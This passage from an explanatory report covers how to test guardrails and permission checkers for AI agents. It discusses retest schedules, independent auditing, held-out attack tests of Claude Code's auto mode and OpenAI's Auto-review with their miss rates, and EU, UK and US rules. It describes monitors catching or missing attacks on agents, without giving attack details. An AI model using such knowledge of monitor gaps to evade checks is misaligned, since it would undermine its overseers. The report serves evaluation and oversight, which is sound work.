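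Repeating 2,000 paired tasks after every change would be expensive. After a code change, the makers can first replay a large set of recorded commands through the old and new versions. If the verdicts, messages and delays match, the outcome results probably still apply. After a model change, they can first run the hazard tasks with the library off, since the library cannot prevent more harm than the agent causes without it. If the new model loses files in only 5 of the 500 hazard tasks, the library can prevent losses in at most 1 per cent of those tasks, and a full trial may not be worth running.

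Testers also need to leave time for repairs. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead, because repairs may take that long, and acts before the risk reaches the limit. If the retailer's limit on the miss rate is 1 per cent, the rate is rising by 0.2 percentage points a week, and a repair takes four weeks, the retailer has to start the repair when the rate reaches 0.2 per cent.

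Fixed retest dates are also useful because they can catch changes that nobody noticed. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a new assurance service for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. A quarterly schedule alone is too slow for hosted models, because a vendor could replace the model the day after a retest and leave the certificate out of date for almost three months.

### Who should do the testing

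Developers who test their own tool tend to repeat their misunderstandings and have a reason to stop once the results look good. Engineers therefore use independent verification and validation, in which the testers choose their own methods, answer to different managers and control their own budget. Desai adds that a firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the controls it assesses, and that a favourable report can mislead customers if major risks were outside its scope. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, but both points are sound.

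Outsiders need only the library, the specification and a disposable machine to check the verification claim. To check the validation claim, they also need the customer's tasks and incident records, and permission to turn the tool off for some users.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit, lists three uses of third-party assessment in its comments to NIST: confirming a developer's own tests, applying independent methods and adding capacity. Independent methods are the most valuable of these for a guardrail, because an assessor who only repeats the makers' 3,000 commands will confirm the 0.2 per cent miss rate without finding that the rules do not cover overwritten files.

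Outside checks seem to be uncommon in research on AI alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations, which is much easier for an author than inviting someone else to test the claim.

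A held-out test set contains cases that a tool's maker never sees and so cannot tune the tool to. Apollo Research used one to retest auto mode, Claude Code's permission checker, after Anthropic strengthened it against an earlier set of synthetic attacks. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

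The retest is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, but the combined miss rate of 7 per cent includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic did not publish a separate miss rate for the held-out set, and it warns that 7 per cent is not the miss rate on real traffic. The retest measured detection, so it belongs in the first branch of a case for auto mode.

An independent test can still be uninformative. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. But nearly all the attacks also failed without it. With permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, the average success rate was 0.09 per cent, or about 2 in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced every attempt. Auto mode could therefore have lowered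 the success rate by at most 0.09 percentage points. To measure how much a tool contributes, testers need attacks that often succeed without it.

The same evaluation shows how quickly results can become outdated. A rival permission checker, OpenAI's Auto-review, let through 5.83 per cent of attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time Anthropic published this figure, OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review, and Anthropic acknowledged that the update could change the result.

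### What current rules require

Three sets of rules now deal with whether safeguards work. All three apply to developers of advanced AI models, so none directly covers a small company that sells a command checker.

| Rules | Legal status | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary means of complying with binding law | No set specification for individual tools | Yes, for safeguards against the largest risks |
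| UK AI Security Institute's principles | Recommendations | Yes | Partly |
| US accord and December deadlines | Voluntary pledge | Yes | Unclear |

The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code of Practice for these models as a voluntary tool for meeting those obligations. In the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise "the importance of continuously assessing" how effective their risk mitigations are. This is a form of validation because it checks whether the mitigations reduce the risk. The Code does not prescribe comparing results with a mitigation switched on and off in ordinary use.

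Signatories must also have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, according to a passage quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The chapter covers models with systemic risk, not AI systems, and an agent with a guardrail on a laptop is a system. The Frontier Model Forum notes that systems with added safeguards often behave differently from the underlying model and need different tests. Evidence gathered under the Code may therefore provide little information about an installed guardrail.

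The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers whose models people might misuse. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and judges whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute also recommends that third parties gather the evidence or assess it.

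Checking safeguards against a written requirement is verification. But the Institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. This describes an outcome, so strong evidence that safeguards meet it would also partly validate them. That evidence would still lack a baseline, because a user whom the safeguards stop may get the same help elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues, who include Institute staff, supply one. They use the red team's results to estimate harm with the assistant available, then subtract the harm they would expect if it did not exist.

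SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company should have an internal team that checks whether its safety controls operate as intended, which is verification. An external auditor then assesses whether the controls are working. "Working" could mean that the controls run as designed or that they reduce harm, so it is unclear whether the accord requires the auditor to validate them.

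The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a written standard to verify the controls against. There is no deadline for finishing the audit.

Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor or what independence requires. Two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, one of which might only confirm that the guardrails were switched on. Companies can remove the ambiguity themselves by contracting the auditor to assess both whether each control meets its written standard and how much harm occurs with and without it.
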